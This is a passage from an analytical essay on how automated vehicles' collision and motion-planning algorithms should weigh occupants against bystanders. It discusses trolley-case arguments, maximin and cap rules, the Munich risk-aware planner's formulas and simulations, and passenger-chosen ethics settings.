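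A carrier's duty to protect its own passengers can also make them less safe. If two driverless taxis are about to collide and each protects its own passengers by shifting danger to the other, both sets of passengers may end up in more danger than if each car had minimized the total risk. They would then have reason to want their carriers to agree to weigh everyone's safety equally. The duty still matters where it leaves no one else worse off, as when a company decides how well to maintain its brakes or whom its staff should help first after a crash.

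### Turning a car on a bystander

Foot's tram driver could not avoid killing someone. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the choice to a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, five people die, but the bystander has not killed them. Turning the trolley means killing one person. Foot's ranking of duties implies that the bystander should leave the switch alone, yet Thomson thought it permissible to turn the trolley. She also thought it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, and philosophers have been trying to explain the difference ever since.

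Thomson changed her mind in *Turning the Trolley* (2008), concluding that the bystander must let the five die. She added a third track, on which the trolley would kill the bystander. She argued that morality does not require anyone to make that sacrifice, but that a bystander who would not die for the five cannot decently make the workman do so instead. The same holds without the third track, because the workman is no more obliged to die for the five than the bystander was.

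Automated vehicles often have something like that third track. A car that can either hit a sunbather or fall into a ravine has an option that harms its occupant instead of a stranger. A planner that always protects the occupant imposes on the stranger a harm that the occupant refuses to bear. It does so to save the occupant, whereas the bystander would be saving five other people. Someone who accepts Thomson's later argument therefore has even less reason to allow such a planner than to allow the bystander to turn the trolley.

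The importance of the distinction between harming and allowing harm depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a boulder falls in front of a car that cannot stop in time, and the only escape is a sidewalk with someone on it. Swerving would kill the pedestrian, while staying in the lane would fail to save the passenger from the boulder. If killing is worse than failing to save, the car should stay in its lane. In Millar's tunnel, the car itself would kill someone either way, so the distinction does not settle the choice.

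Other cases favor the passenger. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses an example by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair in which the brakes of an empty driverless car fail as it approaches five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to send a small automated car with one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair consider this wrong, as Thomson did with the man on the footbridge. The doctrine of double effect supports this view. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) lists four conditions for the doctrine, including that the harm must not be the means to the good result. Someone could object that the car's weight stops the crash and the passenger's death is only a side effect. Woollard's account avoids that dispute because it gives passengers a claim against others using the car that encloses them. An ethics module would therefore have to distinguish between keeping its own car from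 hitting a third party and using the occupied car to block another vehicle.

Such distinctions may not apply to machines. Woollard cites the philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who place autonomous machines closer to natural disasters, which violate nobody's rights, than to human agents. On their view, a machine has no duties and only the results of its behavior can be good or bad. Programmers also write the whole policy in advance. Programming a car to stay in its lane is as much an action as programming it to swerve, so it is hard to see why staying in the lane should count as merely allowing harm.

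Woollard replies that the rule against harming protects the victim, whose body is no less their own when a machine hits it. People already accept that a driver who freezes while their car skids into a pedestrian has harmed the pedestrian, and society could extend that convention to driverless cars. But the permission to stand by exists to protect people from having to put their own bodies at the service of others, so it does not apply to an empty car. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians, and a car that could save them by knocking the motorcyclist aside, which would kill the motorcyclist. He thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard answers that if the intervention were permissible and there were no serious legal or technical obstacles, a regulator could reasonably require it of an empty car as a condition of using the road.

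Occupants might still appeal to self-preservation. Kauppinen imagines Sherry, a careful human driver whose car is careening towards a sunbather, and leaves open whether she must steer into a ravine, since that may be too much to require of her. But a programmer's own life is not at stake, so they cannot use the same excuse. Kauppinen also thinks it reasonable to ask users to accept in advance a minute chance of dying, even if it would be unreasonable to ask a driver to accept almost certain death.

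### Protecting whoever is worst off

The philosopher Derek Leben starts from fairness instead. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) borrows a thought experiment from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their position in society. For each possible maneuver, the car estimates every person's chance of survival. It then picks the maneuver that a self-interested person would accept without knowing which of those people they were. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that this person would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case.

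In the landing example, the worst-placed person has an 80% chance of survival on the road, 85% in the field and 60% in the river, so maximin selects the field. The principle gives nobody extra weight for being inside or outside. It will still often protect pedestrians, because a belt, an airbag and a steel frame usually give occupants a better chance of survival. But if the alternative is a ravine, the occupant may be worst off. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben defends the same principle more broadly as a solution to the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings.

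Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that there is reason to reject this answer. A familiar worry about maximin is that it lets a tiny gain for one person outweigh enormous losses for others, as in this invented case:

| Maneuver | Occupant's chance of survival | Chance of survival for each of ten pedestrians | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
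| Brake in lane | 10% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Swerve | 11% | 12% | 9.69 |

Maximin chooses the swerve because the lowest chance of survival is 11% if the car swerves and 10% if it brakes. Almost nobody would call that fair to the pedestrians, and self-interested people probably would not choose the rule either. The economist John Harsanyi objected to Rawls in 1975 that people who have an equal chance of being anyone should maximize the average outcome. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these eleven people would have about a 91% chance of surviving if the car brakes and about 12% if it swerves.

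A defender of Leben's proposal could treat small differences in survival as ties and break them by the number of deaths. That would save the pedestrians, but it would also bring back the counting of lives that he meant to replace.

In his 2019 article, Keeling objects on practical grounds that algorithms such as Leben's assume the car has accurate survival odds for each person, when it may not even have an accurate count of the people involved. In the table, an error of two percentage points in one estimate would reverse the choice. Maximin is especially sensitive to such errors because one person's estimate can determine the choice.

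Maximin may also penalize people for protecting themselves. Menon and Alexander mention a choice between hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet and hitting one without. The helmet improves its wearer's chance of survival, so maximin would aim the car at the rider wearing it. Minimizing expected deaths has the same flaw. Neither rule accounts for the fact that the rider without the helmet is worse off partly by choice.

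### The pedestrian who should not be there

If an occupant can lose some protection by choosing to travel, a pedestrian may also lose some by choosing to run into traffic. Kauppinen imagines three students racing home from a party who jump over a wall in front of a truck that cannot stop. The driver can hit them or steer onto a footpath where a man named Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks steering at Sven would be wrong, even though it would put one life at risk instead of three, because the students' recklessness created the danger.

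Kauppinen then changes the runners but keeps the case nearly the same otherwise. Three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off a closed course and jump over a barrier into traffic, reasonably believing that the road is shut. They bear no moral responsibility for the danger, and he thinks the driver should now steer towards the one pedestrian. On his account, a person is responsible only if they were in a position to know that their action could create such a danger, could have acted differently without an unreasonable burden, and acted voluntarily.

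Kauppinen's claim is about who should bear an unavoidable harm, so it isn't refuted by the objection that nobody deserves to die for a careless step. A stronger objection is that a car cannot tell the two groups apart, since its sensors would detect three people coming over a barrier in both cases. Kauppinen concedes that software would need to read minds, an ability he did not expect soon. He suggests that humans might take over driving where cars mix closely with other people, but admits that total accidents would probably rise. Waymo's record with pedestrians suggests that better judgments about recklessness in a handful of crashes could hardly make up for the injuries that human drivers would add.

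Crossing illegally is a bad measure of responsibility, and so a poor basis for giving someone less protection. The people who do it include small children, confused patients and people whose crossing signal is broken, as well as reckless students. A system can also give them less protection without anyone having argued that it should. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg was doing when an Uber test car killed her.

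Companies have an interest in shifting responsibility to people outside the vehicle. Borenstein and colleagues cite the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who asked pedestrians to be lawful and considerate around automated cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the industry had promised to eliminate traffic deaths but was now making that depend on everyone else changing their behavior. Proposals for cyclists to carry electronic beacons raise the same problem. If designers come to rely on beacons, a cyclist who leaves one at home could be in more danger than before.

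Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default instead of taking evasive action. This simpler policy achieves part of Kauppinen's result without judging anyone. A truck that brakes in its lane never swerves into Sven, whoever the runners are, but it also hits the three innocent marathon runners when it could have hit one person instead.

The reasoning about reckless pedestrians may also apply to human drivers. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016), people may have to revise their views on the ethics of driving once automated cars are safer and cost about the same as conventional ones. Someone who insisted on driving would then impose an avoidable risk and, on Kauppinen's account, would be more liable in a collision with an automated car. Applying this to people who cannot afford a new car would be harsh, and *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution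 in Hybrid Traffic* also calls for fairness to the occupants of human-driven vehicles.

### What trolley cases can tell a designer

Most of these arguments rely on trolley cases, which are invented scenarios with two options and known results. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that such cases differ too much from the programming of cars. In a trolley case one person must act at once, while groups of people program cars long before any crash. Trolley cases also leave out who is responsible for the danger. Finally, a car has only probabilities, and Nyholm and Smids called reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about certain outcomes.

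In 2018 another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, added that trolley cases may hardly ever occur. A car going slowly enough to choose between victims can probably stop, and one going too fast to stop may not have enough control to choose. He also thought the cases fit poorly with engineering, since they suggest explicit rules while developers increasingly use neural networks. Finally, he thought they address the wrong question. Because people disagree about morality, society needs an acceptable compromise more than one person's verdict.

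Keeling defends trolley cases by comparing them to the ideal gas law. No real gas consists of sizeless particles that collide without losing energy, yet the law describes well how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. A trolley case similarly removes distractions to test whether one feature of an action matters. The tram driver and the surgeon cause the same number of deaths, so if people are right to judge them differently, something besides the number of deaths must matter. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether cars ever face such cases.

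Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, likewise compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments, and stresses that the problem is to explain why two similar cases seem to call for different answers. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, consider this use of contrasting pairs the most promising defense of unrealistic cases, though they leave open whether it succeeds. Kauppinen's two groups of runners show why such pairs are useful. The car's options hardly change between the two groups, so the different verdicts must come from the runners' responsibility.

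Keeling responds to the objection about risk that a car still needs a value for how bad each outcome is before it can multiply by a probability. If it cannot predict whether a pedestrian will step out, it can evaluate braking and not braking in both cases and then weight the results by probability. In his view, trolley cases help to settle the values, and decision theory deals with the uncertainty.

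If trolley cases show that killing is twice as bad as letting die, a planner can double the relevant risk. But many people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge would refuse however many lives it saved, and their view provides no multiplier. Forbidding every small chance of killing would keep all cars off the road. A designer must therefore either turn the prohibition into an ordinary weight or apply it only above some level of risk, which is roughly what a third-party cap does. Trolley cases can support having such a cap, but they cannot show whether it should be one in a thousand or one in a million.

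Keeling accepts that cars cannot follow algorithms that take whole trolley cases as inputs, partly for the reason Himmelreich gave about neural networks. He wants the cases to inform engineers and other designers, not to serve as instructions for the system. The problem with neural networks is less serious than it looked in 2018 if the car has an ethics module, which can apply explicit rules to options that a learned planner has proposed. Woollard cautions that even perfect answers about human drivers might not carry over to autonomous cars, because nobody has settled whether a car's behavior counts as the act of its user, its maker or the car itself.

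Himmelreich's point about disagreement holds up best. Keeling replies that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and still have broad support, and that a popular rule can be immoral. Both replies are true, but people agree about murder far more than about the ravine case. Even a sound argument for an occupant weight of 0.8 would not give whoever made it the right to install that weight in everyone's car.

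### Which way the arguments point

Counting lives supports giving occupants and third parties equal weight. Leben's concern for the worst-off does too, in the sense that it ignores whether a person is inside or outside the vehicle, although in ordinary traffic it will mostly protect people who are not enclosed in a vehicle.

Two arguments support giving priority to third parties. The first is that occupants chose the trip and benefit from it, which is true of most adults but not of children. The second is that harming someone is worse than failing to save someone, which applies when a car could protect its occupants only by steering into a person who was not in its path.

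The reasons for giving occupants priority include the carrier's duty to its passengers and the responsibility of people who recklessly create a danger. The distinction between harming and allowing harm also favors occupants when sparing others would mean using the occupants' car as a barrier. Each reason applies only in limited cases. The carrier's duty does not justify running someone over, and a car can rarely tell who has been reckless.

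Someone who accepted the stronger part of each of the six arguments would start from a weight of 1, perhaps slightly lower for adults, then cap the risk to any one bystander and prohibit using passengers as shields. None of the arguments justifies a standing weight above 4, which Michelle White's estimate implies for people who protect themselves by driving large vehicles.

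## Writing the ranking rule

An occupant weight near 1, with a cap on the risk to bystanders, is a moral position. Before a planner can apply it, someone has to decide how to measure harm, whose risks to count and how to combine several people's risks into one score. Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published the formulas and code of their planner, so anyone can work out what each part does. A few parts have effects that a reader would not expect from their names.

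### From a predicted path to a risk

The planner's neural network predicts where each other road user will be at intervals of a tenth of a second. Each prediction is a two-dimensional bell curve that peaks at the most likely position. The planner calculates the collision probability by adding up the part of the curve that falls inside the area its own car would occupy at that moment. This probability accounts for uncertainty about what other road users will do, but not for errors in detecting them or in steering the car.

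Harm depends on how sharply the collision changes a road user's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is:

ΔvA = mB / (mA + mB) × √(vA² + vB² − 2·vA·vB·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two parties meet, and the fraction in front of it makes the lighter party's speed change more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.6 mph and the car's by 1.4 mph.

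A second formula turns this change into a harm H between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1·Δv − c2))

The curve is S-shaped, with little harm at low speeds and a steep rise in the middle. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to the US crash records, and c2 depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. H is the estimated probability of an injury of at least grade 3, or "serious", on a standard six-grade medical scale. The formula does not distinguish between a death and a serious injury that the victim survives. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

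They also chose to leave out age and sex, even though this makes the estimate less accurate. Goodall cites an analysis of fatal crashes in which a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same crash, and a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A planner using those figures would steer away from older women and towards young men. Goodall expected many people to find that disturbing.

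The planner also omits the number of people in each vehicle, which is harder to defend. It calculates one risk per road user and treats a vehicle as a single road user because it has no data on how many people are inside. In Gary Marcus's bridge case, the bus with forty children would count as one road user.

For a whole path, the planner keeps only the highest risk that a road user faces at any moment, with p as the collision probability:

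R = max over time of (p × H)

Adding up the risk at each moment would count the same possible collision many times. But if the rule uses only the highest risk at any moment, a path that stays close to a cyclist scores no worse than one that comes equally close for an instant.

### A limit on acceptable risk

The planner then sorts the paths into four levels. The lowest contains paths that the car physically cannot follow, and the next contains paths that lead to a collision if everyone moves as predicted. The third contains paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and the top contains valid paths. The car must take a path from the highest level that isn't empty.

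The limit also covers the car's own occupants. For them, the planner combines the risks from several possible collisions into the probability that at least one of the harms occurs. Risks of 10% and 20% combine to 28%, because 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28.

Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), shows how the limit works on a country road. An automated car is behind a slow scooter, with trucks coming the other way. Without a limit, the planner selects an overtaking path, and the risk it accepts grows as the car falls further below its target speed. With a limit of one in ten million, the overtaking paths drop out of the top level and the car stays behind the scooter, without needing a specific rule about scooters or following distances.

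Geisslinger chose that figure only for illustration, and the original article gives no value. A companion article, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), tested several thresholds in simulation and found that lower ones can reduce risk. The limit applies to one planned path at a time, so it does not restrict the total risk from a thousand permitted overtakes.

### Four terms in one score

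If several valid paths remain, the planner compares them with a cost function. Its risk part has four terms. In the table, n is the number of road users, including the automated car, and R and H are each road user's risk and harm.

| Term | Formula | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|
| B, total risk | (R1 + R2 + … + Rn) / n | Less risk overall is better |
| E, equality | average difference between the risks of any two road users | Nobody should bear much more risk than others |
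| M, worst-off | (largest H)^γ | The worst possible injury should be as mild as possible |
| V, responsibility | r1·R1 + r2·R2 + … + rn·Rn | People who cause a danger have a weaker claim to protection |

The planner combines them as follows:

risk cost = wB·B + wE·E + wM·M − wB·V

This is the formula in the July 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues. Another copy of the preprint misprints the last term as a second B, which would cancel the first term.

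Geisslinger uses small invented cases to show that none of the first three terms works well alone. In one case, the first option certainly does the greatest possible harm to two people, and the second gives one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury. The equality term ranks the first option as better because both people face the same risk. The worst-off term leaves out probability, so it ranks certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people as better than a 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each. The total-risk term ranks a 50% chance of the greatest harm to one person as better than a 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each of two people.

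This worst-off term also differs from Derek Leben's proposal, which compares people's chances of survival, because it ignores how likely a collision is. A one-in-a-million collision with a pedestrian at 40 mph produces the same M as a likely one. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks M to compensate, but it also widens the gap between severe and milder harms. If γ were 10, a harm of 0.9 would count about 350 times as much as a harm of 0.5.

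Combining the terms does not always remove their faults. Suppose two road users face risks of 4% and 1% on one path, and 4% and 3% on another. The second path is worse for one road user and no better for the other. With equal weights, however, B and E add up to 0.055 for the first path and 0.045 for the second, so the planner prefers the second. This happens whenever wE is more than half of wB. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their first test. The dissertation uses the average answers from an online survey, which are 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, and these weights avoid the problem in this example.

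### Discounting people who cause the danger

The responsibility term gives less weight to road users who create a risk. The planner calculates the area each one could reach while obeying traffic rules. If a collision would happen outside that area, for example because a cyclist has cut across a lane, the planner assigns the cyclist a responsibility r between 0 and 1. It also assigns every motor vehicle a small r because of its mass. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger, and they leave the exact values of r to later research.

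They gave V the same weight as B so that the car would never gain by endangering a responsible person. The formula printed in the preprint does not achieve this, because it divides B by the number of road users but does not divide V. If there are three road users, one of them a cyclist with r = 0.5, the cyclist's risk has a weight of one third in B, and V then subtracts one half. The resulting weight is negative, so the planner's score improves as the cyclist's danger increases.

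Geisslinger warns of this outcome in the dissertation and divides V by the number of road users as well. The cyclist's risk then counts for a third minus a sixth, which is half the normal amount. The equality term can still cause the same fault. With the dissertation's weights, adding danger to a responsible road user improves the planner's score if that person has the lowest risk of anyone in the scene and an r above about 0.55.

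Because B is an average over all road users, it also gives less weight to one person's danger when more people are present. When valid paths exist, the planner adds the risk cost to costs for lost time and discomfort. A pedestrian with a 1% risk adds 0.005 to B when only the pedestrian and the car are present, but 0.0005 when there are 20 road users. The cost of a five-second delay is the same in both cases. Based on B alone, the car would accept ten times as much danger to the pedestrian to save the same time on the busier street, unless the maximum acceptable risk prevented it.

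### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger compared several versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-built traffic situations. The "selfish" version minimizes only the risk to its own car, and the baseline has no risk terms. The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to all third parties minus the harm to unprotected road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

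| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Unprotected road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (0.53 / 0.12 / 0.35) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all, since avoiding a collision to protect the occupants also protects anyone the car would have hit. The selfish planner cut total harm by 13.14 compared with the baseline, and the ethical planner cut it by 13.47.

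Choosing ethical over selfish planning mainly changed who was hurt. Harm to unprotected road users fell by 56%, from 3.41 to 1.50, while harm to the planner's own car rose by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the automated car. But harm in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 increase in the automated car. Most of the added harm therefore fell on other motorists, who, like the cyclists, had not chosen to ride in an automated car.

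The planner that only minimized total risk did slightly better overall than the full mixture and almost as well for unprotected road users, so the other two terms added little in this test. Equality alone gave unprotected road users the best protection, but it caused 36% more total harm than minimizing total risk did. Although the worst-off rule should help unprotected road users most, it caused them more than three times as much harm as minimizing total risk did.

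The ethical and selfish totals differ by only 0.33, which is less than one serious injury in 2,000 scenarios, and the dissertation gives no error range for the difference. The scenarios are also unusually hard. In the 2023 CommonRoad competition, the winning planners solved 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. The simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react to the automated car, so some collisions happen that a real driver would have prevented. Geisslinger left the responsibility term out of the test for the same reason.

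The result may also depend on the weights. In the first test, which used equal weights, Geisslinger and colleagues found lower calculated risks for third parties under the ethical planner, but the harm to third parties in simulated crashes was similar under both planners. Readers can try other weights with TUMFTM's public code, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, which includes the ethical, selfish and standard settings. A full run takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor.

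In most individual scenarios, the ethical and selfish paths look almost the same. But Geisslinger found some in which the choice of principle changed the car's position after two seconds by more than 10 meters. An inspector who wanted to see the moral trade-off would learn more from those scenarios than from a random sample.

A designer can also penalize risk while training the planner. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes EthicAR, an automated driver that learns by trial and error, with a penalty for ethical risk. Its upper level outputs a target position in the road and a target speed. This could work well in traffic, but it doesn't produce a ranked list of paths on which an ethics module could record an override.

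### Risk from the other driver's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the automated car's point of view. If the car overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and then cuts in, the planner calculates a low risk because it has the car's planned path and the other vehicle's position. But the other driver has not seen the car coming and may be in more danger than the planner calculates.

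Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each pair, one to the automated car and one to the other road user. The second depends partly on how well the other road user can predict the car's movements. With N other road users, the three settings are:

- egoistic cost = (w / N) × sum of the discounted risks to the automated car
- altruistic cost = (w / N) × sum of the discounted risks to the other road users
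- collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

The sums cover every moment in the planning period and every other road user. The discount depends on how far ahead a moment lies, and w sets how much risk matters compared with staying on course. The collective setting corresponds to an occupant weight of 1 if each vehicle carries one person. The altruistic setting corresponds to a weight of 0, and the egoistic setting ignores third parties.

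In the simulations, the altruistic setting, in which the car ignores its own safety, produced the highest total risk. It put the car in much more danger but often reduced the risk to others only slightly more than the collective setting did.

The car made almost as much progress with the collective setting as with the egoistic one. At T-junctions, it covered an average of 52.3 meters with the egoistic setting, between 51.7 and 52.0 with the collective one, and as little as 46.4 with the altruistic one. In one merging scenario with the collective setting, the car sped up into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed down and merged into a wider gap further back.

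These results are for calculated risk, not crashes. The simulated vehicles do not react to the automated car, so a surprised driver does not brake or swerve. In real traffic, the surprise might cause a collision or only frighten someone, and a planner should not weigh those outcomes equally. T-junctions make up 547 of the 683 scenarios, so the averages mostly describe one kind of maneuver.

### The landing sites under rival rules

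The aircraft with the failed engine shows how much the form of the rule matters, because people who agree on the risks can still choose different landing sites. On the road, each of the two occupants faces a 5% risk and three other people face 20% each. In the field, each occupant faces 15% and one other person faces 2%. In the river, each occupant faces 40%.

In a weighted sum with occupant weight *w*, the costs are:

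- road: 0.60 + 0.10*w*
- field: 0.02 + 0.30*w*
- river: 0.80*w*

The road ranks above the field only if 0.20*w* is greater than 0.58, so the weight *w* must be above 2.9. The river ranks above the field only if 0.50*w* is less than 0.02, so *w* must be below 0.04.

| Rule | Site | Expected deaths, occupants | Expected deaths, ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *w* above 2.9 | Road | 0.10 | 0.60 |
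| Weighted sum, *w* between 0.04 and 2.9 | Field | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Weighted sum, *w* below 0.04 | River | 0.80 | 0 |
| Lowest maximum risk to any one person | Field | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Third-party cap of 10%, then safest for occupants | Field | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Third-party cap of 1%, then safest for occupants | River | 0.80 | 0 |
| Occupants strictly first | Road | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Third parties strictly first | River | 0.80 | 0 |

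The Munich cost function, with the dissertation's weights and no responsibility term, also selects the field. Its worst-off term does not distinguish between the sites, because someone could die at any of them and the term ignores how likely that is. The total-risk and equality terms both favor the field.

People who disagree about the occupant weight may still agree about where to land. The rule selects the field at weights of 0.8, 1 and 2. It selects the road at the weight above 4 implied by Michelle White's estimate for large vehicles.

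### Weights and uncertain estimates

When the weight is close to a crossover, small errors in the risk estimates can change which option a weighted sum favors. With a weight of 1, the aircraft would choose the field unless the true risk to each person on the road, estimated at 20%, were below about 7%. With a weight of 2.5, the road becomes the better choice at 17%, and an aircraft with a failing engine could hardly estimate a stranger's risk of death to within three percentage points. A designer could test for this by varying the estimates and checking whether the choice changes. If it does, the planner could prefer the option that does well across the whole range of estimates.

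The weight itself is harder to check, because no measurement can show that 1.5 is right and 2 is wrong. A designer who uses several terms has to choose even more weights. In Geisslinger's simulations, the weights that balance risk against speed and lane position came from experiments with the baseline planner, not from a moral principle. These weights affect pedestrians at least as much as the choice between equality and total risk does, since they determine how much danger the car accepts to save time.

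Behavior can reveal weights that nobody has written down. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, starts from the assumption that a machine's behavior is the best possible under some weighted sum of risks, and works backwards to the weights. Suppose a car could move slightly to the left, which would reduce a cyclist's risk by 3 in a billion and increase the occupant's by 1 in a billion. If the car stays exactly where it is because the two effects balance, its occupant weight must be 3. In general, the weighted changes in all the risks must add up to zero at the chosen position:

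w1·(dr1/du) + w2·(dr2/du) + … = 0

Each r is a risk, and u is what the car controls, such as its speed or position. When the control period spans several moments, Bontempi adds up these changes.

The same reasoning applies to emergency braking. If a designer narrowly decides against a more sensitive setting that would prevent one more collision for every 500 additional needless stops, the designer values a collision at about 500 needless stops. Bontempi tested this inference on 20 simulated decision-makers with known ratios and recovered those ratios.

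The method also has a moral use. Bontempi imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert that drives the same way in the crowded center of Naples. An Italian driver who accepts this behavior thereby implicitly gives human life less weight than the car's designers did, because the same driving endangers more people in Naples.

The calculation gives one equation for each situation, so an investigator needs several situations to work out several weights. It can also mislead if the machine does not use a weighted sum. An aircraft that lands in the river because of a 1% cap would appear to have an occupant weight below 0.04, although its designer may not have valued occupants so little.

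### Worst-off rules and strict priority

Minimizing the highest individual risk does not require anyone to choose an occupant weight, but it shares maximin's fault of ignoring everyone except the person at greatest risk. If each of the three people on the road faced a 14% risk, just below the 15% that each occupant faces in the field, the rule would select the road, even though expected deaths would be 0.52 there and 0.32 in the field. It would do the same with thirty people on the road, each at 14%.

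Strict priority has a different weakness. The second goal almost never matters. If third parties come first, the aircraft goes into the river even if landing in the field would expose the person there to a risk of only one in a million. The occupants' safety could affect the choice only if two sites posed exactly the same risk to people on the ground, and calculated risks rarely match exactly.

A designer might treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences in ground risk of less than one percentage point count as ties, and the aircraft can reach three other sites:

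| Site | Risk to one person on the ground | Risk to each occupant |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 30% |
| Y | 0.9% | 20% |
| Z | 1.8% | 10% |

Y beats X, because their ground risks count as tied and Y is safer for the occupants. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because their ground risks differ by 1.8 points, which is too much to ignore. A planner that compares sites in pairs could choose any of the three, depending on which pair it compares first. It can avoid this circle by comparing every site with the one that has the lowest ground risk, and it then chooses Y. If X becomes unreachable, however, the planner switches from Y to Z, even though neither site has changed.

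### Caps that demand too much

Unlike a weighted sum, a third-party cap limits the risk to each bystander however many occupants are in danger. But a 1% cap rules out the field as well as the road. This removes the 2% risk to the person in the field and raises the risk to each occupant from 15% to 40%. Expected occupant deaths rise by 0.50, which is 25 times the 0.02 fall in expected deaths on the ground.

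None of the arguments for protecting bystanders supports such a ratio. A small error in an estimate could also cause the whole sacrifice. If the aircraft estimated the ground risk in the field at 0.9% instead of 2%, it would land there.

The cap can be too weak as well as too strict, because it limits each person's risk separately. A site where a hundred people each face a 0.9% risk of death would pass the 1% test, but the expected number of deaths on the ground would be 0.9, more than the total at any of the three original sites.

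The Munich planner's fallback would not help here, because it applies only when no path meets the limit. The river meets the 1% limit on ground risk, so a third-party cap with the same fallback would still send the aircraft there.

A designer could suspend the cap when obeying it would add more than, say, five times as many expected deaths among occupants as it would prevent on the ground. The aircraft could then land in the field, where the ratio is 25. The cap would still exclude the road, since choosing the river instead adds 0.70 expected occupant deaths and prevents 0.60 on the ground, a ratio of less than 1.2. This rule seems close to what most of the moral arguments support, but the threshold of five is another weight that someone has to choose.

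## Letting the passenger or the manufacturer choose the setting

The passenger and the manufacturer are the private parties with the most direct stake in the choice of an occupant weight or a cap. The passenger's survival may depend on it, and the manufacturer writes the software and is responsible for its defects.

### Consent and the person at risk

Jason Millar's case for letting the passenger choose, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), starts with Jane, a patient who has an implanted defibrillator and faces end-of-life decisions. If the device stays on, it may restart her heart against her wishes. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy because it acts on behalf of whoever chose its setting. Jane's doctors know more about the implant than she does, but that doesn't entitle them to decide for her.

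Millar regards the car in his tunnel problem as the same kind of proxy. If Google's engineers program it to always protect its passenger, Steve, it acts on Google's behalf, even if Steve feels obliged to risk his life for a child. Millar considers this paternalistic even when Google's choice matches Steve's, because Steve had no part in it. He argues that Steve, not Google, should decide, because Steve's life is at risk. On Robohub, Millar suggested that a very old driver might always sacrifice herself for a child, and that an animal lover might hit the wall to spare a deer.

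Millar's article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine lists the conditions for medical consent. The patient must understand the implications, decide without pressure, have a reasonably full set of options and remain free to change their mind. A factory default that nobody explains to the passenger fails the first condition. Millar therefore proposes that designers tell users which settings have moral consequences and ask them to choose, but only about matters serious enough to justify the trouble.

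This argument works well against the company, since engineering skill gives Google no authority to decide whether Steve should die for a child. But it doesn't show that Steve has the authority to sacrifice the child for himself. Unlike a patient who refuses resuscitation, a passenger who chooses self-protection risks someone else's life. The child in the tunnel meets none of Millar's four conditions, since nobody told the child about the setting or offered a choice.

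Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrates the objection with a pizza delivery. A customer can presume that the driver agrees to bring the pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that the customer's car avoids hitting the back of a truck. People on the street may tacitly accept the ordinary risk of careful driving, but not an extra risk that a stranger adds by changing a setting.

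The medical analogy still supports half of what Millar wants. A patient may donate a kidney but may not demand one. Similarly, Steve may accept more danger to spare the child, because he bears it himself. This would let a passenger lower their own occupant weight below the standard that applies to everyone, but not raise it. If Steve's daughter is in the back seat, he cannot freely lower it, because he would also be putting her in more danger.

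### The ethical knob

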